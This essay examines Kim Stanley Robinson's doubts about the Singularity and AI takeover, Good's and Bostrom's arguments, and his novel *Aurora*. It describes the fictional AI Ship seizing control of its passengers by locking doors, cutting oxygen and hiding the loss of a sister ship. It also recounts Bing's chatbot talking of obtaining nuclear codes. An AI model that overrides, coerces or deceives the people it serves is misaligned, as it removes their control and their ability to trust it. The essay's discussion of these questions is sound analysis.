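# Kim Stanley Robinson's doubts about superintelligence and how they stand after the AI boom

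## Robinson's case against the Singularity before ChatGPT, and the case he rejects

Kim Stanley Robinson is an American novelist who writes science fiction about futures he thinks could happen. His Mars trilogy of the 1990s follows the settlement of Mars over about two centuries, and *Aurora* (2015) is about a failed voyage to another star. Locus' *Kim Stanley Robinson* (2020) lists degrees in literature and English and a doctoral thesis on the novelist Philip K. Dick. He is not an AI researcher, but he has readers in the industry, and the New Statesman (2019) reported that Google and Facebook invited him to their conferences.

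In interviews from 2012 to 2019, Robinson rejected the idea of a technological Singularity, a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events. These interviews came before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Robinson's remarks on AI are mostly a few sentences long, in conversations about his novels, so readers have to infer some of his reasoning.

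### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, gave the word "Singularity" its present meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use, for a point at which accelerating technology would end human affairs as we know them. Vinge uses the word more narrowly, and considers its essence to be the arrival of intellects greater than ours.

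The underlying argument is older than Vinge's essay. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. AI researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

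Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a loop of this kind can also peter out. Suppose the first round of redesign brings a gain of 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the round before. If *r* is one half, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good gave a reason to expect a loop but not a value for *r*.

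The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this gap in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide public. Superintelligence here means a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of the improving, that effort and skill rise with its own ability. Progress then speeds up, unless the difficulty rises at least as fast.

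Bostrom did not say that any of this was near. He argued that if people build machines that surpass us in general intelligence, our future will depend on what those machines do, much as the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. He worried most about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Robinson mainly doubts that people will build machines that surpass us in this way.

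### "Too many ifs"

Robinson's earliest remarks in this record come from a video interview with Adam Ford, in which he called the Singularity "a metaphor only" and said that a machine intelligence powerful enough to "self-evolve" would take "too many 'ifs' coming right". 33rd Square's *Kim Stanley Robinson Discusses Utopia, The Singularity and Transhumanism* reported the interview in July 2013, but the *List of interviews* on the fan site KimStanleyRobinson.info places it at the Humanity+ conference in December 2012. Humanity+ promotes transhumanism, the use of technology to push human abilities and lifespans past their present limits, so Robinson was speaking at his opponents' conference.

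The first phrase makes more sense beside something he wrote years later. In an email interview of spring 2019, which Nadis, in *Hold the Starships*, published the following year, Robinson compared science fiction to a pair of 3-D glasses. One lens shows a possible future and the other a symbolic portrait of the present. On that account the Singularity might be a fair picture of how fast technology feels now and still be worthless as a forecast. Robinson dislikes people who mix up the two. He told Handmer (2015), in *Visions of the future with Kim Stanley Robinson*, that science fiction statements presented as solid science amount to a hoax, and possibly a dangerous one. (His example was physicists who say that 90% of humanity will die in an ecological disaster.)

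The second phrase is an argument, and one can test it. 33rd Square's report gives no list of the ifs, but a plausible set of five would be these:

- Machines reach the level of the best human engineers.
- Machines that good can redesign themselves.
- Each redesign makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder.
- Chips, energy and experiments keep up.
- Nobody stops the process.

If the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply. Five conditions at 90% each give 0.9⁵, or 59%, and five at 50% each give 3%. The core of what Robinson told Ford is sound, because a story can seem reasonable at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole.

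But the multiplication depends on the assumptions that the conditions are independent and that there is only one way to reach the outcome. The table uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, to show what happens when each assumption fails.

| Assumption | Each condition at 90% | Each condition at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent conditions, one route | 59% | 3% |
| Five conditions that hold or fail together | 90% | 50% |
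| Three independent routes, five independent conditions each | 93% | 9% |

Some of the conditions are surely linked. Good's argument amounts to a proof that the first two are nearly the same, since a machine that beats us at all intellectual work also beats us at designing machines. Bostrom discusses several routes besides ordinary AI, including emulating a scanned human brain and enhancing people biologically, and he argues that a block on one path leaves the others open. But the bottom row makes his argument look stronger than it is, because the routes share conditions. If redesign gets harder faster than the designers get better, the explosion fails on all of them.

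Counting ifs works well against forecasts that name a date, such as Good's. The website Boys Who Cried AI, which keeps a record of such forecasts, quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. But 33rd Square reports that Robinson thinks we will never see a Singularity. Counting ifs is a much weaker argument for that, because an "if" that fails in one decade can come true in a later one.

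### The same argument about starships

Robinson has made the same kind of argument, at far greater length, about travel to the stars. In 2016 he told Cokinos, in *On Recreating Earth*, that the project may not be impossible "in the purest sense", but that its many extreme difficulties add up to "the functional equivalent of an impossibility". He also says in International Business Times' *Kim Stanley Robinson Interview* that the difficulties "in combination" mean we probably can't go.

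For interstellar travel, he does list the ifs, with numbers for some of them. If the distance from the Earth to the Sun were one metre, he says in Barnes & Noble's *A.I., Poetry, and the Generational Divide*, the nearby star Tau Ceti would be 800 kilometres away. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need so much fuel to slow down that the fuel would make up about 90% of its weight, he told Paulson in *What Could Happen If We Did Things Right*. He also thinks any sealed ecosystem small enough to launch would break down over the centuries of the trip.

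Even on star travel, Robinson's confidence has varied. Kimon (2016), in *There Is No Planet B!*, quotes him from an online chat as saying that it is not "absolutely impossible" and might suit the year 5000. In 2019 he told Nadis that some of the problems were unsolvable, meaning that no future technology he believes in could solve them, but added that he might be wrong. Baxter, Benford and Miller (2015) quickly objected to the line in *Aurora* that no starship voyage will work. They said such a strong claim needs backing, even when a novelist makes it in fiction.

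The starship comparison supports Robinson's argument against the Singularity less than it might seem to. A starship's crew has to solve every problem on one voyage, without resupply, and a single failure can kill everyone, so the probabilities of solving each problem multiply. AI developers can try again after a failure. Many teams work in parallel, and a machine that falls far short of superintelligence still earns money to fund the next attempt. Robinson also bases his case about starships on measured distances and known biology, and he has nothing comparable for minds.

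He did offer one general principle that would cover both. In a 2015 interview with the Guardian, which Kimon, in *AURORA*, excerpts, he said it is "always wrong to extrapolate by straightforwardly following a curve up". Technologies, he argued, follow a logistic curve, an S shape that climbs steeply and then flattens as it nears a limit. He was defending the modest machinery in his novel and did not apply the point to AI, but it bears on Good's explosion. The standard formula is

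$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where *L* is the limit, *k* sets the steepness and *t₀* is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so someone living on the lower part of the curve can't read *L* off the data. Robinson is very likely right that machine intelligence has an *L*. But the Singularity does not require infinite intelligence, only an *L* well above the human level. Human brains run on about 20 watts inside a skull that has to fit through a birth canal, and it would be a strange coincidence if the physical limit on thought sat just there.

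### Whether the machines would ignore us

The Ford interview also contains a fallback position, which 33rd Square gives only in paraphrase. Robinson reportedly thinks that machines capable of recursive self-improvement would probably ignore us and move on, leaving humans in their animal state. He reportedly likened this to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953). The novel offers little comfort, however, because the beings who outgrow humanity are human children who join a larger mind and destroy the Earth as they leave.

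Bostrom answers this position by arguing that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paper clips can both do more with more energy, matter and computing hardware. So a machine could harm people without hating them or even thinking about them. Similarly, most humans ignore gorillas, but some clear the gorillas' forests. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" that people need scarce resources to live and a machine may have other uses for them.

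Bostrom shows that a machine would have a reason to take resources, but other reasons could outweigh it. A machine with a modest goal might need very little. Nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system lies off the Earth, so a machine that left might leave us most of what we use. But it would start here, and the nearest power stations and factories would be ours. Robinson's version turns out well only if the machine leaves early, needs little, or cares about us, so his side of the argument also depends on uncertain conditions.

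### Talking computers as tools

By 2015 Robinson had written *Aurora*, a novel narrated mostly by Ship, the AI that runs its starship, and the character had made him think harder about the subject. He told Paulson that summer that he used to "scoff" at AI and was now "a recent convert" to finding it interesting. He still had a low opinion of existing computers, which he called very fast adding machines with no internal states and no thought.

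He made an exception for the quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary machine can. If anyone could build one, he said, it might achieve processing power like a human brain's. His doubt therefore rested partly on a guess about hardware, and the large language models that came later run on ordinary chips.

He was least sure of himself in the 2015 conversation with Barnes & Noble. "I don't know much about A.I., and I don't think anyone does," he said, because the terms are fuzzy. He expected the illusion of a conscious partner to grow stronger as computers talked back faster, and he thought machines might pass two well-known tests. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The Winograd schema, as Robinson described it, involves applying general knowledge to particular questions in a way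 people find easy.

The Winograd schema is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In his original example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the machine must work out who "they" are. The answer is the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a machine can only get both right if it has picked up something about councils and protests. Robinson asked whether even these tests were low bars, and said he wasn't sure.

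He sounded much surer when Dave Haeselin interviewed him about *Aurora* for the magazine Public Books. The interview took place by October 2016, when Kimon quoted from it, and e-flux's *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history* reproduces the answers on AI. Robinson says "There will be no Singularity" and that humans will go on making history. Computers might pass the Turing test, he says, but "that's a low bar" because people are easily fooled. He says talking computers "will still be tools" that won't be conscious as human brains are or well placed to act in the world.

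The point about consciousness, even if true, does not refute Good's argument, because Good defined his machine by what it can do, and a machine with no inner life could still design a better one. The remark about acting in the world matters more, because a system that only answers questions is easier to treat as a tool than an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions. But Robinson partly withdrew that remark in the same sentence. He recalled that Ship does "a fair job" of controlling events and steps in to stop a civil war. He attributed this to the quantum computer he had imagined for it, and conceded that progress in quantum computing is hard to predict.

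Robinson's line about history, in which he told Haeselin that humans will remain "the responsible parties", can mean two things. If he meant that people will deserve the blame for what their machines do, no advance in AI could refute him. If he meant that people will keep the decisions in their own hands, he was making a forecast, and his flat denial of a Singularity suggests that he was. Yet he wrote to Nadis in 2019, "Every prediction about the future of human history is always wrong." He was defending the 1970s report *The Limits to Growth*, whose dates critics had attacked, but the statement also applies to his own predictions.

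### Uploading as a substitute for heaven

Haeselin also asked whether AI doubters might come to look like traitors to humanity's reach, as opponents of star travel do in *Aurora*. Robinson thought so. In the e-flux text, he says that people like to think of humans as transcendent, and that once they give up on a religious afterlife, they redirect that longing toward spreading through the galaxy or uploading their minds into computers and living on there. He calls uploading "bad science fiction" that badly misrepresents what we know about brains, and mentions Scientology and "the frozen heads scam" as examples of what happens when people take such stories too seriously.

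He developed the idea in 2019, when Nadis asked him about Silicon Valley figures who reject death. "It looks religious to me," Robinson replied. Ordinary people used to grow up believing in an immortal soul, he said, but science now suggests that the mind dies with the body, and people look for a new story that lets them keep hoping to live forever. He admitted that he would like to live longer himself, and said that he did not want to assume too much about what others believe.

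Robinson's diagnosis plausibly explains why some people find uploading attractive, but it isn't evidence about whether uploading would work, since a comforting belief can be true. His objection about brains is stronger, though he gave it only one sentence. The diagnosis also doesn't address much of the case for superintelligence. Brain emulation is only one of the routes Bostrom describes, and Good's argument doesn't involve an afterlife. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be dangerous by default, which is hard to read as a longing for heaven, although religions also predict apocalypses.

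## The starship computer in Aurora

When Robinson told Haeselin in 2015 or 2016 that talking computers would still be tools, he immediately thought of a counterexample from his own work, Ship, the narrator of *Aurora*. Ship is his longest portrait of an AI. It fits his view that there will be no Singularity, but fits much less well with his view that such machines will stay tools while people make the decisions.

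### How Ship becomes a narrator

The starship leaves the Solar System in 2545, carries about two thousand people in 24 enclosed landscapes, and takes some 170 years to reach Tau Ceti. When the story opens, near the end of the outward voyage, the ship's ecosystems are slowly failing and the chief engineer, Devi, is keeping them running.

In *A Sleepless Night Aboard the Spaceship* (Robinson, 2015), an excerpt from the novel, Devi talks to the ship's computer in her kitchen in the middle of the night. The part she talks to, which she calls Pauline, speaks in a voice based on her mother's and sometimes babysits her daughter, Freya. Devi asks how the voyage began and learns that the computer has kept all the recordings but no summary, so she orders it to "make a narrative account of the trip that includes all the important particulars". It asks how to do that, and she doesn't know either.

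The order is hard to carry out because an account that included everything would take longer than the voyage itself, as Stephanie Foote points out in Post45's *Stuckness*. Ship starts with lists of names and technical specifications. In an exchange quoted in Adam Morgan's review for Strange Horizons, Devi tells it to get to the point, and it replies that there are many points and that it needs an algorithm for ranking them. It also has trouble with idioms such as "cut to the chase". Eventually it builds the story around Freya.

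Robinson explained the difficulty to McKinnon, host of the podcast *Seldon Crisis*, in an undated interview that followed his 2022 memoir of the Sierra Nevada. He said Ship has two centuries of film from every room but no mechanism for sorting it, so it has to work out what humans consider significant, partly by reading novels. Ship can have a perfect memory and still be bad at obeying Devi's simple order, because the word "important" in it refers to human concerns that nobody has written down for the machine.

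Ship's prose changes as it learns. Robinson told Paulson in 2015 that its chapters retrace the history of the novel. At first Ship reports only what a camera could see, because it can't guess what people are thinking. Its last chapter is a stream of consciousness that presents its own thoughts.

Ship, the starship's computer, is never sure that it is conscious. In 2016 Robinson described it to Cokinos as a narrator that "doubted it had a consciousness at all". It calls itself "we" because it consists of many systems working together, and it rejects "I" as presumptuous. *Neocybernetic Posthumanism and the AI Imaginary* (Clarke, 2021) quotes a passage in which Ship suggests that its self may be nothing more than the story it is telling, then objects that it is bigger than its story.

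Ship calls itself "I" only at the very end. It returns to the Solar System too fast and without the fuel to brake, so it slows down by swinging past the Sun and the planets repeatedly. It drops its passengers off at Earth, but its next pass of the Sun destroys it. McKinnon noticed the switch to "I" in its closing words, and Robinson said very few readers had.

Robinson became more inclined to call Ship conscious. He told Paulson that "maybe it wouldn't have consciousness," though he wondered who could say at such processing speeds. With McKinnon, he spoke of a consciousness coming into being without expressing that doubt, and he was willing to call Ship living.

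### The civil war

The crisis begins when colonists land on Aurora, a moon in the Tau Ceti system, and an alien organism starts killing them. The survivors try to return to the ship, but frightened passengers kill them at the dock to keep the infection out. The passengers then split over whether to settle elsewhere in the system or go back to Earth, and start fighting.

Up to this point Ship has mostly watched. Now it locks every door between the landscapes and puts out fires with artificial rain, according to Strange Horizons. It also shouts orders and lowers the oxygen in the air, which affects people's bodies directly. Ship reflects that locks, lights and loud voices are not overpowering weapons, but this understates its power, because controlling the air in a sealed habitat puts everyone's survival under its control.

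Some passengers ask, "What gives you the right to do this?" Ship replies, "WE ARE THE RULE OF LAW," in a chorus of a thousand voices at a volume just below the threshold of pain.

That is a poor answer to the question, because laws usually get their authority from people who can change them and remove the officials who enforce them, and the passengers can't remove Ship. Ship gives the reader a better argument, that it decided to act after considering the history of the voyage and all other known history. That history includes a second starship, which set out with theirs and was destroyed in the 68th year. Ship's strongest case for emergency rule therefore rested on an event that, as Foote notes, it had hidden from the passengers and reveals to them only while they are deciding what to do next.

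Nobody consented to the intervention in advance, but Ship wasn't overthrowing a free society, since these people had never had much choice about how they lived. Robinson told Barnes & Noble in 2015 that only the first generation chose to go. Everyone born later had to accept population control and the other constraints that kept the ship alive. "Even if fully democratic, the situation itself would be totalitarian," he said.

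Ship also leaves the biggest decision to the passengers. Once the fighting stops, it moderates a debate, and the passengers agree to split up. Nearly half stay to try to settle another moon, and the rest turn back. An AI takeover would have to last, so this is not one, but Ship keeps every power it used and could use them again. On the way home the crops fail and the passengers go into experimental hibernation, which leaves Ship to decide everything for them. They accept this, although the alternative is starvation.

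### Limits and powers

In some ways Ship is quite weak. It exists to run one vessel and can't leave it. The vessel is wearing out, and in another passage quoted by Clarke the passengers call it sick and say they can't replace its parts because they live inside those parts. Late in the voyage, bacteria infest Ship's circuits. Robinson told McKinnon that even if Ship had survived the Sun, its nuclear power would have run out four or five hundred years later. Ship gets better at its work over the years, but it doesn't set off anything like Good's intelligence explosion. It is hardly a superintelligence, because although it can out-calculate anyone on board, it takes a long time to learn what any competent storyteller knows.

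None of this stops Ship from overruling two thousand people. It has cameras, microphones and sensors throughout the vessel, and Strange Horizons calls its knowledge and power within the landscapes "godlike". Most of that power comes from controlling the doors, water and air in a place the passengers can't leave. A much simpler computer with the same controls could also have locked them in, though it would have been worse at judging when to do so. Robinson presented his denial of a Singularity and his claim that humans will go on deciding as parts of one view, but Ship shows how the first could be true and the second false, since a machine can take decisions away from people without being superintelligent.

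Robinson's phrase "a fair job" was an understatement. He attributed Ship's abilities to its quantum computer, which he says in the e-flux text "gave me license" to imagine something far faster and more complex than any computer we are likely to see in our time.

The novel gives the quantum hardware a limited role. In the kitchen scene, Devi complains that an ordinary computer would have been enough, and the computer replies that the quantum part speeds up factoring, which helps with navigation. Factoring has no obvious bearing on understanding people or stopping a riot. The computer becomes a narrator through Devi's order, her criticism of its drafts and its own reading. Robinson told Paulson that a machine novelist would need to read a lot of novels, try to abstract the rules of storytelling and then try writing one. He assumed that this would take a quantum computer, but large language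 models learn from text without one.

### Why Robinson made Ship the narrator and then destroyed it

Robinson made Ship the narrator late in the writing, because of a dream. He told McKinnon that the book had been turning into a depressing kind of prison novel until he dreamed that the ship said to him, "I need to be the narrator of this novel." He counts this among the dozen most significant dreams of his life. He woke up, wrote it down and groaned, because he had to throw out his drafts and rewrite everything except the first and last chapters. After that he enjoyed himself, because he could give a novelist's problems to a machine. In 2015 he had given Paulson a drier explanation, that he likes his narrators to be characters and that a starship would need a powerful AI anyway.

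Robinson told McKinnon that he destroyed Ship because he wanted to leave the returning humans as orphans on Earth, without the comfort of thinking that Ship would sort things out for them. The ending is strong, but it is in some tension with his claim that humans will remain the responsible parties, because he had to burn up the machine before these characters were fully responsible for themselves.

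The rest of the novel's world is closer to his stated views. People still run the Solar System centuries from now, and they argue so long over whether to turn on the laser that could slow the returning ship that they almost doom it. When International Business Times asked in 2017 why so little had changed there, Robinson said that 800 years is not that long and that human progress as a whole will probably follow a logistic curve.

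### What critics have made of Ship

Clarke, a scholar of literature and systems theory, reads Ship as a "magnificent exception" to how fiction usually imagines AI. HAL 9000 in *2001* turns on its crew. Wintermute, in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, discards the man it used to get free, and the operating system in the film *Her* leaves its human boyfriend for the company of other AIs. These machines become fully themselves by breaking off contact with people, while Ship does so by talking to them. Devi coaxes it into being, it always addresses its story to her, and it finds meaning in the "labor of love" of bringing her people home. Clarke concludes that the novel depicts humans and machines working together without domination.

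This reading fits Devi's lessons and the voyage home better than the civil war, which Clarke doesn't discuss. The passengers behind the locked doors might well have called Ship's conduct domination. Clarke doesn't treat Ship as a model of real AI. Following the sociologist Elena Esposito, he argues that today's algorithms can communicate with us without understanding anything or having a self. Ship needs a self because it is a narrator. Clarke's view of today's algorithms is close to Robinson's own view of existing computers.

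Daniel Carter is less comfortable with Ship's tender side. In The Outline's *The meaning of life, according to a spaceship*, he considers the passage where Ship defines love as a way of giving attention, when the crops have failed, the passengers are in hibernation and Ship is almost out of fuel. Carter asks why a novel so careful about physics and ecology should give one of its key moments to "a machine philosophizing optimistically about love". He comes to accept what Robinson calls angry optimism, the belief that disaster will come and something better may follow, but his doubt about the scene is fair.

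The Mumpsimus' *Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2015) suggests a more practical reason for Ship: an AI narrator suits Robinson's taste for exposition. Strange Horizons adds that critics have long accused him of summarising events he should have dramatised, and reads Ship's struggles as a clever reference to a writer's choices. If that is right, some of Ship's personality comes from what the book needed and is little evidence of how Robinson expects computers to turn out.

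In his earlier novel *2312* (2012), quantum computers called qubes are everywhere but "have not yet reached true sentience", according to its Kirkus review. The heroine's qube is named Pauline, though Robinson told Barnes & Noble that he reuses details like this for fun and that each novel has its own history. People involved in a political conflict on Venus secretly put some qubes into humanlike bodies, and human investigators arrest these qubes and exile them on a starship. Humans both make and confine the dangerous machines, which is much closer to what Robinson told Haeselin than anything Ship does.

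### Fiction and forecast

Reactor's reviewer thinks the main purpose of *Aurora* is "to chart the rise of an AI", but Robinson told International Business Times that his plan was always to show that humanity can't go to the stars. He told McKinnon that he later turned that argument into an essay because the writer Cory Doctorow asked him to. He was far less committed to Ship, the starship's computer, as a prediction. When Barnes & Noble asked whether AI would really develop as Ship does, he said "Maybe".

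*Aurora* shows that Robinson could imagine in detail a machine taking control of a whole society without malice, and that he thought this would take a quantum computer. Readers can't infer from the novel how likely he considered it, because novelists often choose an improbable event to make a better story. They also can't infer how a real system would behave with Ship's powers, since Ship lets the passengers choose their own course after the civil war because Robinson wrote it that way.

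## What Robinson has said since ChatGPT

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a New York Times reporter published a long and unsettling conversation with the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, told him that it loved him and talked about getting hold of nuclear codes. McKinnon asked Robinson about the story on the podcast *Seldon Crisis*. The interview took place between 16 February, when the Times ran the story, and 28 February, when McKinnon announced the finished episode in Daily Kos' *Future visions with Kim Stanley Robinson*.

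Until then Robinson had mostly been describing machines that didn't exist. Now he had a real one to explain.

### "It doesn't want it"

McKinnon wondered whether our culture had unwittingly taught AI to be dystopian. "Absolutely," said Robinson. As he understood it, the program has a vast store of human sentences, and when it gets a prompt it trawls through them for similar ones and blends the results. He guessed that dystopias outnumber utopias in that store by about a thousand to one, then said it might be a hundred to one and that he didn't know. If someone asks such a program what it wants, it finds the essays, editorials and novels in which an AI wants to take over the world, and it gives the same answer. "It doesn't want it," he said. He traced the declaration of love to old stories about robot wives by Lester del Rey and Isaac Asimov. (He was probably thinking of del Rey's "Helen O'Loy"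 of 1938, in which a household robot falls in love with one of the men who modified her.)

He also suggested telling ChatGPT to base its answers on the British magazine *Interzone* and leave out three American magazines, to see whether the answers changed. British science fiction writers imagine AI minds more favourably than American writers do, he said, partly because of Iain Banks, whose Culture novels are full of witty and benevolent machines. The experiment is a good idea, but a model can't set aside part of its training on request, so a proper version would train two otherwise identical models on different stories.

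Robinson called what the program does "merely doing a file search", which is wrong in an important way. Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and it can then answer from those numbers without looking up any story. Bing's chatbot could also search the web, but it didn't need to search to produce its declaration of love. A file search can only return what is already in the files, while a model can combine what it has learned into sentences that nobody has written. Robinson partly recognized this, since he also called the output a "gooey amalgam". His point about dystopias still holds, because a model trained on thousands of takeover stories will learn their patterns however it stores them.

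The step from there to "It doesn't want it" is much harder. People also pick up many of their desires from stories, so tracing a threat to stories doesn't prove that there is no desire behind it. Robinson said that taking over the world is what the program has "been trained to want", and then denied that it wants anything. Whether it does may not matter much for safety. An AI agent with access to real systems could do real damage by playing a villain, even if it wanted nothing, while a chatbot playing the same part only produces text. Robinson was talking about a chatbot in a search engine and didn't discuss agents.

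In 2012, Robinson reportedly said that machines able to improve themselves would probably ignore us. His later remark about a product he thought quite simple doesn't correct that claim, which was about the motives of a hypothetical machine far more capable than people.

### Impressed, up to a point

Early in the conversation with McKinnon, Robinson complained that "absurdly simplistic algorithms" were writing "absurdly simplistic texts" and that people were already amazed. Later he said "I am impressed", referring to how well the program approximates an average of all the sentences it has seen. The two remarks are compatible if he was impressed by how far such a simple method could get.

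Robinson repeated his earlier view that the Turing test is a very low bar. He predicted that the next versions would pass it "for a while and then they'll give themselves away, presumably". He reasoned that a machine that retells an average of our stories will make odd mistakes, but added, "I don't know."

This forecast is hard to disprove, because a machine that hasn't slipped yet might still slip later. Turing made a more specific prediction in 1950, that by about the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. By that standard, a machine that fools people for a while has passed. Robinson was in effect conceding that a machine could pass Turing's version of the test and predicting that it would fail a longer one.

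He was more generous about fiction, and said he believed in AIs writing novels "way more" than in humans going to the stars. He said it would take enough processing power, "self-learning or recursive learning", and good human guidance on what to aim for, which he called "difficult, but not impossible". In 2015 he had hoped quantum computers would provide brain-like processing power. This time he didn't say quantum hardware was necessary, though he mentioned that Ship had it.

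Robinson's mention of "recursive learning" is probably not a retreat from what he told Ford in 2012, when he said a machine that could "self-evolve" needed too many ifs to come right. A program that learns from its own drafts gets better at writing novels, but recursive self-improvement requires it to get better at building AI. The comparison with star travel is also weaker praise than it sounds, because AI novels could be far more likely than interstellar flight and still be unlikely. Robinson told McKinnon that his wife had repeatedly told him to stop calling interstellar flight impossible, and that he had fallen back to calling it extremely difficult and extremely unlikely.

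### Who uses it, and for what

After that interview Robinson talked less about what AI is and more about what people do with it. In December 2023 he appeared on a podcast co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and has invested in AI companies. In their show notes, *Kim Stanley Robinson on narrative and civilization*, Hoffman and Finger (2023) write that Robinson explained how AI may change the way humans organise themselves, and they list "the strength of AI programmers" as a topic.

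*The future, accelerated*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives more detail from a 2024 conversation with Robinson, though mostly in his hosts' words. According to this account, he described how citizens could use generative AI, which produces text and images, to help develop policy proposals. This would extend Taiwan's existing online consultations, in which software sorts people's comments and finds points that opposing groups agree on. He called it "rapid-response governance" and warned that malignant actors could "pervert it from the top".

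This is the most hopeful thing he is on record as saying about real AI, but there are reasons for caution. The Centre, a think tank that campaigns for better governance of new technology, names Robinson as a major inspiration, and the claim that AI "could transform policymaking" is its paraphrase. In his own words about the decade he was more balanced, speaking of "a race where the bad and the good are both accelerating".

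The Centre quotes only a few words of his warning about the top, which deserves more discussion. If a million citizens draft proposals with the same model, whoever sets up that model can tilt all the drafts slightly in one direction, and no single citizen would notice. A government could also use AI to summarise the replies, and so decide what the public appears to have said. Robinson doesn't go into mechanisms like these. In both cases, the danger comes from people with power over the machine, even if it does exactly what they tell it to do.

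By early 2025 Robinson was asking whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was worth pursuing. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Matey (2025), who writes a newsletter on climate and the environment, had asked him about using cheap solar power to desalinate seawater. Robinson called this a test of civilisation. He said plenty of clean energy could do great things, but if it all gets "burned on chasing AGI" while people still lack clean water and toilets, then some people are choosing to ignore the poorest.

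The amounts of electricity are large enough to take Robinson's complaint seriously. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours. A data centre drawing one gigawatt uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough to desalinate almost 7 million cubic metres, or 100 litres each for nearly 70 million people. But switching off the data centre wouldn't by itself get water to the people who lack it, because they mostly live elsewhere and need pipes, pumps and somebody to pay for them. The complaint therefore works better as one about money and attention than about electricity. It also leaves open whether AGI is achievable, since someone could object to pursuing it whether they thought it impossible or close.

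Robinson also gave long interviews in this period without discussing AI. The second part of his conversation with Lykkeberg (2025), *To Capture the Present Moment, You Either Write Historical Fiction or Science*, is about climate politics and the form of the novel. In his long talk with Matey (2026), he says that algorithms are "forcing the issue" of what we all read, but he means social media, which he has never joined. Neither interviewer asked about AI, so its absence reveals little about his views. In an undated discussion with John Knych's reading group, Robinson mentioned AI in passing. He said that to write his Stone Age novel *Shaman*, he had to listen to his narrator like one of the modern AIs that turn speech into text.

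### The August 2026 interview

Robinson's fullest recent remarks come from a radio interview of 30 August 2026 in *Speculations on Conjunctural Futures* (Lipschutz, 2026). Lipschutz, a former politics professor, asked whether AI was driving society in a particular direction, with little thought or control. Robinson replied that we are in the middle of this story and that he was "as confused as anyone". He added that he was an English major looking at a black box from outside.

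Robinson said large language models were "doing some things that I'm surprised they can do", and he believed their makers were surprised too. But he thought the makers were too impressed by the technology's potential, and that it was now running into limits. He said the models are "not sentient" and fundamentally work out which word is most likely to come next. Their so-called hallucinations, the false statements they present as fact, are "simply mistakes", he said.

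He has a point about the word "hallucination", which makes an error sound exotic. But "simply" understates the problem, because the same process produces a model's true and false sentences, so there is no separate faulty part to fix. The remark about the next word also roughly describes the basic training, but that training doesn't limit a model's ability, since a program has to get the answer to predict reliably what follows the words "so the answer is".

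Robinson's case for limits relies partly on unnamed experts. He said many of them think AI needs symbolic logic, meaning explicit rules for reasoning, and world models, meaning internal pictures of how things behave that let a system predict the results of an action. He thought these would not be easy to add. Even if the experts are right, the argument applies to only one kind of AI. The lack of these features can delay superintelligence for years without ruling it out, which Robinson seems to concede when he talks about adding them.

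He was much more confident about AI's finances. He called AI a financial bubble and said "part of it is simply a scam". He doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI would manage to go public, because their products cost far more to run than they could earn. He expected the promoters who say they need hundreds of billions to escape to a private island after the crash, while pension funds took the losses and governments perhaps paid for bailouts.

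AI can be a bubble if investors are merely too optimistic, but it is a scam only if somebody knows the optimism is unjustified, and Robinson offered no evidence of that. A crash would not show that the technology had failed. The internet outlived the dot-com crash of 2000, and Robinson himself said that LLMs "will still work". But a crash could still slow progress by cutting off the money for chips and experiments, so continued funding is one of the ifs on the way to a Singularity.

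Lipschutz objected that he suspected he, too, wrote largely by choosing whichever word sounded right after the last one. Robinson partly agreed. Nobody writes "a spry toddler", he said, because "spry" means old but still nimble, and writers learn such things from what they read. Breaking the pattern can be original or clumsy, and it takes judgement to tell which. In his view, good style also carries a spark of its creator's mind, whereas AI prose reads like the lowest common denominator "because it is". Lipschutz pointed out that plenty of people write that way too.

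Robinson made this judgement in nearly the same words in 2023. It is based on how the machine produces prose, when the obvious way to test the prose's quality would be to give people passages without saying who or what wrote them. The judgement is consistent with his belief in AI novelists, since an averaging machine could still write novels, though not very good ones.

He distinguished less sharply between sentient and non-sentient machines when discussing fiction. Lipschutz had opened by asking about Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "There Will Come Soft Rains", in which an automated house keeps running after a nuclear war has killed its owners. Robinson called the house "essentially an AI", "not quite sentient" but "semi aware" of what was happening. So he can imagine something between a tool and a conscious being, though he didn't describe language models that way.

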